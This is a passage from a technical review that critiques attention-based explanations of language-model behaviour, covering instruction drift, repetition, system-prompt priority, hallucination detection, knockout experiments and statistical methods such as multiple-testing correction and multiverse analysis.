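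*HIPO* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found that split-softmax had little effect on five newer models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. On requests that conflicted with the system prompt, split-softmax changed compliance by between −0.05 and +0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, each test had only one user message, so the models had not lost attention over a long conversation. The result is therefore stronger evidence against split-softmax as a general remedy than against attention decay as a cause of drift.

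Other explanations of drift don't rely on attention weights. In an example from *Drift No More?* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B exceeded a word limit on the second and third turns as conflicting requests about style accumulated. It recovered on the fourth turn after a reminder, while GPT-4.1 stayed within the limit throughout. Conflicting pressure would also explain why the chatbots in the 2024 study adopted their partners' instructions. Llama's recovery fits both this explanation and attention decay, because a reminder places the instruction close to the new query. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) still calls attention decay a hypothesis, and adds that training models to give agreeable replies may worsen drift.

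A stronger study would measure attention and compliance in the same conversations with the same model. If attention to the prompt falls no more in conversations that drift than in those that don't, attention decay cannot explain the difference. Measuring the other 1,023 heads could also change the conclusion, since some may keep a steady share of attention on the prompt throughout.

### Repetition in long outputs

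Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers*, use falling attention to the prompt as one of three warning signs that a model's output is deteriorating. At decoding step *t*, their index is

$$F_t = 0.40\,(1 - A_t) + 0.35\,E_t + 0.25\,D_t$$

$A_t$ is the share of attention on the first 64 prompt tokens, averaged over the heads of the last layer. $E_t$ measures how far the model's uncertainty about the next token lies outside a normal range, and $D_t$ measures how far its final vector has moved since the last prompt token. Both run from 0 to 1. The researchers recorded these values at every second token, in answers of up to 120 tokens.

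Tests of the index mainly used 27,405 answers from OPT-2.7B, an older open model. Its rank correlation with the amount of repetition was between 0.82 and 0.86 on three sets of questions, although the abstract gives 0.94. The correlation fell to about 0.4 with only the first 20 tokens, so the index is better for detecting repetition than for predicting it early.

The table gives each part's AUROC for identifying the most repetitive quarter of answers on HotpotQA. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen answer from that quarter scores higher than a randomly chosen answer from the rest, so chance is 0.5.

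| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Whole index | 0.976 |
| Uncertainty alone | 0.954 |
| Movement of the vector alone | 0.929 |
| Loss of attention alone | 0.307 |

In about 69% of pairs, the more repetitive answer had more attention on the prompt. The index is based on the opposite assumption, so the result for attention is worse than chance.

Differences in prompt length may be part of the reason. In a separate test, Marwah and colleagues added neutral filler to the input. Attention to the prompt stayed well above zero with 192 tokens of input but was almost zero with 1,446, which they call an early collapse. If attention were spread evenly, the first 64 tokens would receive 33% of it in the short input and 4% in the long one. Long inputs therefore look "fatigued" from the start, whatever the quality of the output. The first 64 tokens also include the most likely position for an attention sink.

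Marwah and colleagues give attention the largest weight because they consider it the most relevant to following instructions, although their main tests don't measure instruction following. They report in an appendix that the index works with many sets of weights, and works best when attention has a moderate to high weight. This is possible because a signal that predicts badly alone can still be useful in combination with others. But the comparison in the table doesn't include an index built only from uncertainty and vector movement, so it can't show what attention adds. If such an index did equally well, the claim about attention would lose its support, but the detector would still be useful.

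The paper describes the index only as a correlational indicator of risk and limits its main claim to repetition, leaving out factual errors and most failures to follow instructions. It notes that repetition and uncertainty are partly the same thing, because a model is usually very confident about text it is repeating.

### Priority of the system prompt

Chen and colleagues' HIPO method trains models to obey the system prompt when a user's request conflicts with it. The training rewards useful answers but adds a penalty whenever average compliance falls below a target of 0.7. In Qwen3-1.7B, as judged by another language model, compliance on conflicting requests rose from 0.56 to 0.70 and usefulness rose from 0.26 to 0.47.

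To find out what had changed inside the model, the researchers compared its attention on 200 test prompts before and after training. They read only the row of the last prompt token, which the model uses at step 1. In each layer, they kept the heads that attended farthest back, then averaged the attention over those heads and the layers.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
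| Share of the system prompt | 0.8222 | 0.8272 |
| Share of the user's message | 0.0991 | 0.0951 |
| Ratio of the two shares | 9.22 | 9.72 |

The ratio rose by 5%, but the system prompt's share rose by only 0.6%. Chen and colleagues report that the shift is statistically significant, so it is unlikely to be noise. It could still be far too small to explain the change in behaviour.

The choice of heads makes the shares hard to interpret. The system prompt comes first in the text, so heads that attend far back will tend to attend to it more. A share of 0.82 therefore doesn't describe the model as a whole. Much of that share may also fall on an attention sink near the start of the system prompt, in which case the increase of 0.005 could have little to do with the instructions. Reporting the share across all heads, with the sink excluded, would address both problems.

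The choice of step matters too. In both of the paper's printed examples, the trained model begins with "Hello!", whereas the untrained model writes out a plan for its answer. The difference between their attention rows may therefore reflect the greeting more than obedience to the system prompt. Wang, Li and colleagues also found, in other models, that the row at this step represents later attention less well than the next row does. A similar shift at later steps, especially where the system prompt and the user's request conflict, would be better evidence.

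Chen and colleagues acknowledge that attention weights are not strict causal proof, but elsewhere they call the shift in attention the "underlying mechanistic driver" of the method's success. Their own comparison is evidence against that. Besides split-softmax, they tested FocalLoRA, which trains selected heads to attend more to the system prompt, and it lowered compliance on conflicting requests in all five models. Pushing attention towards the system prompt was evidently not enough to produce obedience. Obedience might still require the shift, but they didn't reverse it in the trained model to find out. They also don't report whether models trained by less successful methods show the same shift. If those models do, the explanation is much weaker.

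### Constraints and wrong answers

More attention to instructions can also accompany failure. In *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026) took problems that a model had already solved, turned features of its correct answer into constraints, such as a minimum number of sentences or a word to avoid, and had the model solve the problems again. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a leading model of 2025, solved 91.4% of them again. In one failure, it added 40, 36 and 46 and got 86. Many models with 30 to 70 billion parameters solved between 65% and 85%.

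Constraints don't cause all of this loss. When Qi and colleagues made the mathematics problems longer without changing their meaning, Qwen2.5-7B solved 92.7% of them again, compared with 86.5% when they added constraints. Rewording alone therefore accounts for about half the loss in this model, although they call the effect of length negligible. In GLM-Z1-32B, rewording accounts for only about a fifth.

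For their attention analysis, Qi and colleagues took the smallest set of tokens that together held half of a head's weight. The head's score at that step is

$$\frac{\text{fraction of the set that belongs to the constraints}}{\text{fraction of the whole text that belongs to the constraints}}$$

A score of 1 means that constraint tokens are as common in the set as in the text. At each decoding step, the researchers averaged this score over all heads in the last four layers. Across seven models working on mathematics, failed answers had higher scores than successful ones at most steps, and the gap widened towards the end. The paper plots this as two curves but doesn't summarise the difference in a number.

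Measuring attention at every decoding step and adjusting for the length of the constraints improves on using a single attention share. But the score counts tokens rather than adding up their attention weights. If an attention sink outside the constraints holds more than half of a head's weight, the set of counted tokens contains only that sink, and the head scores zero regardless of how it divides the remaining weight.

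The correction for length can also raise the score by itself. Suppose the constraints have 100 tokens and a head's set always contains the same 20 tokens, 4 of them from the constraints. The score is 2 when the text has 1,000 tokens and 4 when it has 2,000, although the head's attention hasn't changed. If failed answers tend to be longer, they could have higher scores for this reason alone. The attention analysis doesn't match answers by length, and the claim would fail if matching them removed the gap.

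Even a real gap would not establish the direction of causation. Attention to the constraints might disrupt the reasoning, or a model might attend to them more after its reasoning has gone wrong. Harder problems could also cause both the increased attention and the faulty reasoning. Qi and colleagues call interference a plausible explanation but did not change the attention to test it.

The explanation also covers only some of the failures. In others, the model solves the problem but breaks a requirement on the form of the answer. In one programming task, a constraint required the word "close" in the name of a function or variable. Gemini 2.5 Flash put it in the name of the required function, so the program failed even though its logic was correct.

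These findings are compatible with those of Chen and colleagues, because obeying an instruction and solving a problem are different outcomes. When Qi and colleagues asked for certain keywords, models included them over 94% of the time but solved only 84% of the problems. An increase in attention to the instructions could accompany both better compliance and worse answers, so a researcher who measured only one of these outcomes could call the increase helpful or harmful, depending on which one they measured.

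### Detecting hallucinations

Matys and colleagues make a more modest claim for their detector, AggTruth. It uses attention to predict whether part of an answer is unsupported by a passage given to the model. They tried four summaries of each head's attention to the passage: the passage's share of the head's attention, how widely the weights are spread, how similar the head is to the others in its layer, and how far it is from the layer's average. A logistic regression then adds up the heads' values with learned coefficients to label each window of eight tokens.

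The passage's share of attention falls as the answer grows, so Matys and colleagues also give the classifier the passage's fraction of the whole text, which is the share it would have if attention were even. The classifier can only add and subtract its inputs, so it can correct for a typical decline but can't compute an enrichment ratio for each head.

The researchers trained the detector on one task and tested it on another dataset for the same task and on two datasets for a different task. The table gives the AUROC for the summary they chose for each model.

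| Model | Summary of attention | Trained on questions: tested on questions | Trained on questions: tested on document summaries | Trained on document summaries: tested on document summaries | Trained on document summaries: tested on questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Share | 0.72 | 0.67, 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.72, 0.66 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Distance from average | 0.85 | 0.69, 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.77, 0.85 |
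| Phi-3.5-mini | Distance from average | 0.71 | 0.67, 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.70, 0.64 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Share | 0.74 | 0.63, 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.75, 0.63 |

These scores are well above chance, but they still reflect many errors. They are probably a little too high, because the researchers reported the selection of heads that did best on the test sets. GPT-4o supplied the labels. On 75 examples, its agreement with a human expert was 0.7 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

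The choice of heads mattered much more in some models than in others. When the researchers trained on questions and tested on one set of news summaries, Llama-2-7B scored 0.58 with all heads and 0.67 with a selected 48% of them. For Llama-3.1-8B, selection made almost no difference.

The choice of text span also mattered. An earlier detector, Lookback Lens, compares attention to the whole prompt with attention to the generated text. Matys and colleagues retrained it on document summaries from Llama-2-7B, and it scored only 0.52 on both sets of questions, while the passage's share of attention scored 0.72 and 0.66. A researcher who had tried only Lookback Lens might have concluded that attention is almost no help in detecting hallucination in this setting.

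A detector can identify hallucinations well without revealing why a model hallucinates. Suppose a user asks for a date that the passage doesn't contain. The model may attend little to the passage, because nothing in it matches the question, and then invent a date. Low attention would predict the error, but forcing the model to attend to the passage would not supply the missing date.

Another reason not to treat the detector as an explanation is that AggTruth reads the attention row that follows each token, and that row cannot have caused the model to choose the token.

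The learned coefficients don't identify which heads affected the answer either. Matys and colleagues found that the values of different heads were strongly correlated. If two heads always had the same value, a classifier could rely on either one and make identical predictions, even if only one affected the answer. The coefficients in AT2 are more closely linked to influence, because Cohen-Wang and colleagues fitted them to the effects of removing sources.

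Matys and colleagues found that in most of the models and datasets, heads tended to give the passage a larger share of their attention when the answer was correct. This is evidence that attention to the passage predicts correct answers. To support a causal claim, researchers would have to raise that attention and find fewer hallucinations, which the study did not attempt.

### The claims side by side

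| Study and behaviour | Steps read | Layers and heads | Normalisation | Evidence about attention | Result that would undermine a causal claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues: instruction drift | Every step of the replies | One head in layer 24 | None | Co-occurrence in different models; a boost improves compliance | Drifting and stable conversations lose equal attention |
| Marwah and colleagues: repetition | Every second step, up to 120 tokens | All heads in the last layer | None | Predicts worse than chance alone | The index works equally well without attention |
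| Chen and colleagues: obeying the system prompt | Step 1 | Far-reaching heads in every layer | None | Small shift after training | Less obedient models show the same shift |
| Qi and colleagues: errors under constraints | Every step | All heads in the last four layers | Constraints' fraction of the text | Correlation with failure | No gap between answers of equal length |
| Matys and colleagues: hallucination | Every step, using the row after each token | Selected heads from all layers | Passage's fraction of the text, as an extra input | Prediction on new datasets | More attention to the passage doesn't reduce errors |

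## Testing a claim with interventions and repeated measurement

Researchers can test whether a model depends on its existing attention to a system prompt by removing that attention. Increasing it, as split-softmax does, cannot show this dependence.

### Blocking attention step by step

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, introduced the usual method, attention knockout. The researcher chooses some query positions *Q*, some attended positions *K* and some layers $\Lambda$. In every head of those layers, the chosen scores become minus infinity before the softmax:

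$$s_{i,j}^{(\ell,h)} \leftarrow -\infty \qquad (i \in Q,\; j \in K,\; \ell \in \Lambda)$$

The causal mask works the same way. The blocked weights become zero, and the remaining weights grow so that the total is still 1. In the earlier example, blocking "France" would raise the weight of "capital" from 0.23 to 0.61. A change in the output could therefore come from removing "France" or from giving more weight to "capital".

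The researcher can run the model with and without the block, keeping its parameters and the text the same, and compare the outputs. Geva and colleagues used prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", whose correct continuation is "Apple". They tested two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, on about 1,200 facts that each model had completed correctly. Blocking the last position from attending to the subject ("Beats Music") in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the correct answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other words cut it by 35% to 45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers.

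They blocked windows of nine layers in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J rather than single layers. *VLA-Trace* (2026), which applies the method to models that control robots, explains that information can bypass a single blocked layer through the residual stream. The width of the window affects the result. *From Senses to Decisions* (2026) tried windows of 1 to 11 layers on a model that recognises speakers in videos. With one or three layers, the effects were small and noisy. With 11, the effects spread over so many layers that the researchers could no longer see where the path ended, so they used seven.

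A knockout also needs a control, because any block disturbs the model. *Deneb-Vritra* blocks other kinds of links in the same layers for comparison. For a claim about a system prompt, the control could be an equally long part of the user's message that receives similar attention. If blocking either one reduces the model's compliance equally, the test has not shown that the effect is specific to the system prompt.

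To measure the effect on a whole answer, *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) uses teacher forcing. It averages the log-probability of the answer's tokens without the block ($\bar\ell_0$) and with it ($\bar\ell_m$), and reports

$$\Delta_{\%} = \frac{\bar\ell_m - \bar\ell_0}{|\bar\ell_0|} \times 100$$

A negative value means the blocked text had supported the answer, and a positive value means it had competed with the answer. The percentage depends heavily on the starting average. A drop of 0.25 is −50% from an average of −0.5, but only −12.5% from an average of −2.

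Teacher forcing can also hide an effect, because the fixed words of a French response keep the next word French even when the model can't attend to the instruction to write French. The researcher should also let the model write freely with that attention blocked, and score the output. If the claim is that attention causes mistakes, the test should measure whether blocking it corrects them. *Back to the Question* (2026) does this for errors caused by irrelevant images, and reports the fraction that a knockout corrects. Qi and colleagues' claim about constraints and wrong answers would need a similar test.

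### Other paths to the same answer

A knockout that changes nothing doesn't prove that the model ignores the blocked link. In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, Gandikota, Sharma and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model (one that reads both images and text) with 36 layers of 32 heads each. They showed it a row of six panels, each with a letter inside a shape, and asked for, say, the letter inside every heart. The model lists the letters from left to right, separated by commas, so it has to keep track of its place in the row.

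At the comma, whose attention row predicts the next letter, the model retrieves information about the panel it has just answered from. The table shows the effect of blocking the comma from attending to the letter before it. The researchers used only cases that the model normally gets right.

| Layers with the block | Correct next letter |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 0–24 | 96.9% |
| 20–35 | 96.9% |
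| All | 27.4% |

With the block in all layers, the model wrote the same letter again in 67.8% of cases. Blocking the comma's attention to the colon before the list left 99.8% of answers unchanged, so general disturbance does not explain the failure. Either the earlier layers or the later ones are enough for the model to fetch the information.

A researcher who tested only one of these ranges would conclude that the link hardly matters. Narrow windows are likely to miss it too, because any run of six or fewer neighbouring layers lies entirely inside one of the two ranges. This includes the four-layer windows in *Deneb-Vritra* and the five-layer windows that Geva and colleagues used for GPT-J. A sweep through the layers therefore also needs a block across all layers, which *Deneb-Vritra* includes.

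The same problem arises across positions. In a simpler task with a single answer, the prompt ended in "Answer:", and the model predicted the letter at the colon. Blocking every head at the colon from the image left 98.5% of answers correct. The model still relied on the image, because the tokens just before the colon had already read the letter from it. Blocking only those tokens from the image left 96.4% correct. Blocking both those tokens and 32 "gaze heads" that normally read the letter at the colon left only 2.6% correct.

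Blocking attention from the response tokens to the system prompt is therefore not enough. The user's message and the formatting tokens after it may have encoded the instruction during prefill, and the response tokens can still attend to them. A second knockout should also block attention from those positions to the system prompt.

Blocking the gaze heads alone left 88.2% of answers correct, a larger drop in accuracy than blocking every head at the colon caused. The effect of a narrow knockout therefore can't be inferred from that of a wider one. The gaze heads were also nearly sufficient. When only they and the token naming the shape could read the image, the model answered correctly in 95.1% of cases, against 4.8% with random heads in their place. In the review *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) point out that ablations mostly test whether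 a component is necessary, not whether it is sufficient. The two tests can give very different results, as they did here, where the model still answered most questions correctly with the nearly sufficient gaze heads blocked.

Gandikota and colleagues found these 32 heads by intervention. The top 100 heads on an earlier list, which was based on where heads attended while a model described comics, included 23 of them. When the researchers made the 32 heads read from a different image, the model gave that image's letter in 93.7% of cases, compared with 50.0% for the 100 heads from the earlier list. The comparison favours the 32 heads because the researchers selected them on this task, but it suggests that attention patterns are better for finding candidates than for making the final selection.

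Most of these experiments use artificial images. On photographs, blocking the comma's attention to the object just described made the model name that object again in 79.6% of cases.

### Repair and unnatural states

In the single-answer task, the backup was already there before the researchers blocked anything, but models can also compensate after a component is removed. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) removed single heads from Pythia-1B, a small open model, and measured the change over a million tokens. For many heads in the later layers, other parts of the model made up for some of the loss. If a head adds 1.0 directly to the correct token's score, but removing the head lowers that score by only 0.3, the rest of the model has supplied the other 0.7, and the drop greatly understates the head's normal contribution.

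An intervention can also exaggerate a component's importance. Kadem and Zheng warn that ablation can create internal states that never occur in normal use, so a failure may come from the artificial state. Replacing a head's output with its average instead of zero reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Knockout is less artificial in one respect, because the head still outputs a weighted average of real value vectors.

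An attention knockout can mislead when the blocked tokens include an attention sink. Suppose a head gives 0.90 of its weight to a sink at the start of the system prompt, 0.02 to the rest of the prompt and 0.08 to everything else. Blocking the whole prompt multiplies the weights on everything else by 12.5, so a head that had contributed almost nothing now adds a large vector. If the sink is left unblocked, the total weight on everything else rises only from 0.08 to 0.082. I would run the knockout with the sink unblocked, and block the sink alone as a control.

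### Attention and masking side by side

Few studies report both how much attention a piece of context receives and what happens when the model can no longer attend to it. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (Aleksandrov, Bashirov and colleagues, 2026) reports both for Gemma 2 2B. The researchers adapted the model to label abusive comments without changing its parameters, using methods that included prompt tuning, prefix tuning and GEPA. Prompt tuning puts learned vectors called virtual tokens in front of the input, prefix tuning gives every layer learned keys and values to attend to, and GEPA rewrites the text of the instruction.

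With prompt tuning, the attention share of the 20 virtual tokens peaked at 0.252 in layer 7 and fell to 0.021 in the last layer. With prefix tuning, the share of the 500 virtual tokens rose from 0.523 to 0.940 across the layers and stayed between 0.90 and 0.95 during generation. Masking the virtual tokens returned accuracy to that of the unadapted model in both cases. A researcher who measured only the last layer under prompt tuning would have found 2% of the attention on the learned prompt and might have dismissed the prompt as unimportant.

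The gap between 0.940 and 0.021 also shrinks when measured per virtual token, where the weights are 0.0019 and 0.0011. Aleksandrov and colleagues note that the two models differ in random seed and in the number of virtual tokens, so the difference in attention can't be attributed to the method.

Masking a learned context completely is almost the same as deleting it, so the model should perform as it did before the context was added. The test confirms that the improvement depends on access to the context, but not which layers or decoding steps need that access. Masking the context in one band of layers at a time, or only after the first generated token, would help to identify them.

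GEPA's instruction had about 1,850 tokens. In the three layers plotted, attention fell mainly on the opening statement of the task and the closing rule about format, with little on the criteria in between. This seems to match the model's behaviour. GEPA raised the score from 0.28 to 0.62 when the labels had to be in a set order, but only from 0.61 to 0.66 when order didn't matter, so most of the gain came from formatting.

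Attention sinks tend to sit at the start of a text, and the end is closest to the response, so many long instructions might produce the same attention pattern whatever they contained. Aleksandrov and colleagues call the pattern descriptive. Masking the whole instruction does not test the pattern, but blocking the format rule and the criteria separately would.

They also tried a placebo, padding text that matched the length of an adapted prompt but had no useful content. It lowered performance, yet it moved the model's internal vectors in much the same way as the real adaptations did. At layer 6, a shift common to all inputs accounted for 95% of the movement with padding and 96% to 98% with the three adaptations. A study that compares attention with and without an instruction should therefore include neutral text of the same length as the instruction.

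### Measuring a claim again

Suppose a study claims that a chatbot breaks a rule because it attends too little to its system prompt, and the evidence is one averaged row. A researcher could re-examine the claim as follows:

1. Write down the claim and the result that would refute it before looking at any attention weights.
2. Save the exact tokens of each response and rescore the whole response by teacher forcing. For each token, read the row of the position before it.
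3. Plot a grid of decoding steps by layers, separately for responses that follow the rule and responses that break it. Compare them at equal lengths.
4. Report the attention share and the enrichment ratio, with and without sinks.
5. Choose the layers and heads on one set of prompts and test them on another.
6. Calculate the uncertainty by resampling prompts, not tokens.
7. Block attention to the system prompt, in all layers and in windows, and check whether the model breaks the rule more often.

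The grid should keep step 1 separate, because the opening word is often formulaic. Wide bands of layers can hide sharp changes. At layer 20 in Gandikota and colleagues' model, the gaze heads at the comma put 22% of their image attention on the next correct panel, about the same as on each of the other matching panels. By layer 23, they put 62% on the next correct panel and 7% on each of the others.

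The invented example in the table shows why a researcher needs to measure attention both with and without sinks. A 200-token system prompt is part of a 1,000-token text, and the prompt's first token is a sink. In responses that follow the rule, the sink receives an attention weight of 0.60, the rest of the prompt 0.10 and everything else 0.30. In responses that break the rule, these weights are 0.50, 0.125 and 0.375.

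| Measure | Rule followed | Rule broken |
|---|---|---|
| Share, with sink | 0.70 | 0.625 |
| Share, without sink | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Enrichment ratio, with sink | 9.3 | 6.7 |
| Enrichment ratio, without sink | 1.3 | 1.3 |

For the rows without the sink, I removed its weight and rescaled the remaining weights to sum to 1. Both measures support the claim when the sink is included, but the difference disappears when it is removed.

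Testing selected heads on separate data matters because the best of many heads can look good by chance. If the differences measured for 1,024 heads are only independent noise, the highest will typically be more than three standard errors above zero, but that head's expected difference on new prompts would be zero. Gandikota and colleagues ranked heads on 200 pairs of examples, used another 100 to decide how many heads to use, and reported results on 500 more.

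### How many observations there are

Testing 1,024 heads at the 5% level is expected to produce about 51 false positives, and repeating the tests for ten groups of decoding steps raises that to about 512. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review by statisticians, calls for methods that account for multiple testing when researchers screen thousands of a model's components.

The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so a head needs a *p*-value below about 0.00005. This makes even one false positive unlikely, but it can miss real effects. The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected proportion of false positives among the heads it accepts. It sorts the *p*-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest *k* for which

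$$p_{(k)} \le 0.05 \cdot \frac{k}{1024}$$

It then accepts the first *k* heads. For example, if the 40th *p*-value is below 0.00195 and no later one meets its own limit, it accepts 40 heads.

Heads are often correlated, and a permutation test can account for this. The researcher shuffles the labels "followed" and "broken" among the prompts many times and each time records the largest difference between the two groups across all heads. A head's difference under the original labels should exceed 95% of these maxima to count as real.

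Tokens are not independent observations either. Twenty responses of 500 tokens contain 10,000 attention rows, but rows from the same response share a prompt, a topic and most of their text. If any two rows from one response have a correlation *r*, and each response has *m* of the *N* rows, the average is about as precise as one based on

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(m-1)\,r}$$

independent rows.

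| Correlation within a response | Effective number of rows |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 1,669 |
| 0.1 | 196 |
| 0.5 | 40 |

At a correlation of 0.1, treating the rows as independent makes the standard error about seven times too small. Doubling the length of the responses would raise the effective number of independent rows only from 196 to 198, while doubling the number of responses would raise it to 393.

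Resampling by prompt avoids having to estimate *r*. The researcher draws 20 prompts at random from the original 20, allowing repeats, and keeps every response and token from each. They recalculate the result for each of a few thousand such draws and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval. *Back to the Question* resamples its test items 10,000 times. Gandikota and colleagues resample 2,000 times and keep both versions of each matched pair together. With only 20 prompts, the interval is rough and often too narrow, so adding prompts helps more than resampling more times.

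If the data also determined which heads to study, the resampling should repeat that selection. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, did this for circuits, the sets of connections that researchers identify as responsible for a behaviour. They resampled the data 100 times and reran the whole search each time, and the circuits often changed considerably. This was partly because the effect of a single connection, even when they computed it exactly, varied widely between inputs. An average effect can therefore describe any particular response poorly.

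### Repeating the analysis with other reasonable choices

Resampling prompts shows how much a result depends on the data, but not how much it depends on the researcher's choices. Social scientists use specification-curve analysis to examine the effect of those choices. *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis* (2026) explains that they list the reasonable ways to analyse the data, run all of them, and plot the results in order of size, along with the choices behind each one.

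For the system prompt, a researcher might allow four choices of decoding steps, four of layers, three ways of combining heads, the inclusion or exclusion of sinks, and two measures (share or enrichment ratio), which makes 192 analyses. If attention is lower for broken rules in 185 of them, the finding doesn't depend much on these choices. If it is lower in 110, the plot should show which choice reverses it. These counts are not a significance test, because all the analyses use the same data. The researcher also has to exclude poor analyses in advance, such as those that compare raw shares at different lengths, because otherwise many versions of the same mistake could form a majority.

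In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) applied this approach to circuits in GPT-2 small. The task was to complete sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. Mahale fixed the plan in advance and took every option from published software. Of 15,840 analyses, 7,561 produced a circuit. Mahale used a fixed rule to turn each circuit into a statement about which layers were responsible and how many components were involved.

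Two randomly chosen analyses led to different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement, reached in 41.1% of the analyses, was that the behaviour came from many components, mainly in early layers. The second most common, reached in 28.5%, was that it came from a few components, mainly in late layers. Agreeing on the measure of success, the most influential choice, would have reduced disagreement only to 59.4%. Agreeing on the sample of prompts would have reduced it by less than 0.1 percentage points, so two researchers with the same data could still reach opposite conclusions.

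Some of the disagreement came from differences in circuit size. When Mahale compared circuits of equal size and looked only at the layers, 27.1% of pairs disagreed, compared with 38.2% for random circuits. The analyses had therefore found something real, but they didn't agree enough for one to represent the others. The 73.2% figure also depends on which analyses produced a circuit. One measure of success almost always produced one and the other three usually didn't, so that measure accounts for 52% of the results instead of the planned 25%.

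Mahale tested circuits rather than attention weights, in one small model on one task, so the rate of disagreement for attention claims could be higher or lower. A researcher can measure that rate for a particular claim with little work, because one set of saved attention shares, with the sinks stored separately, is enough to run all 192 analyses.
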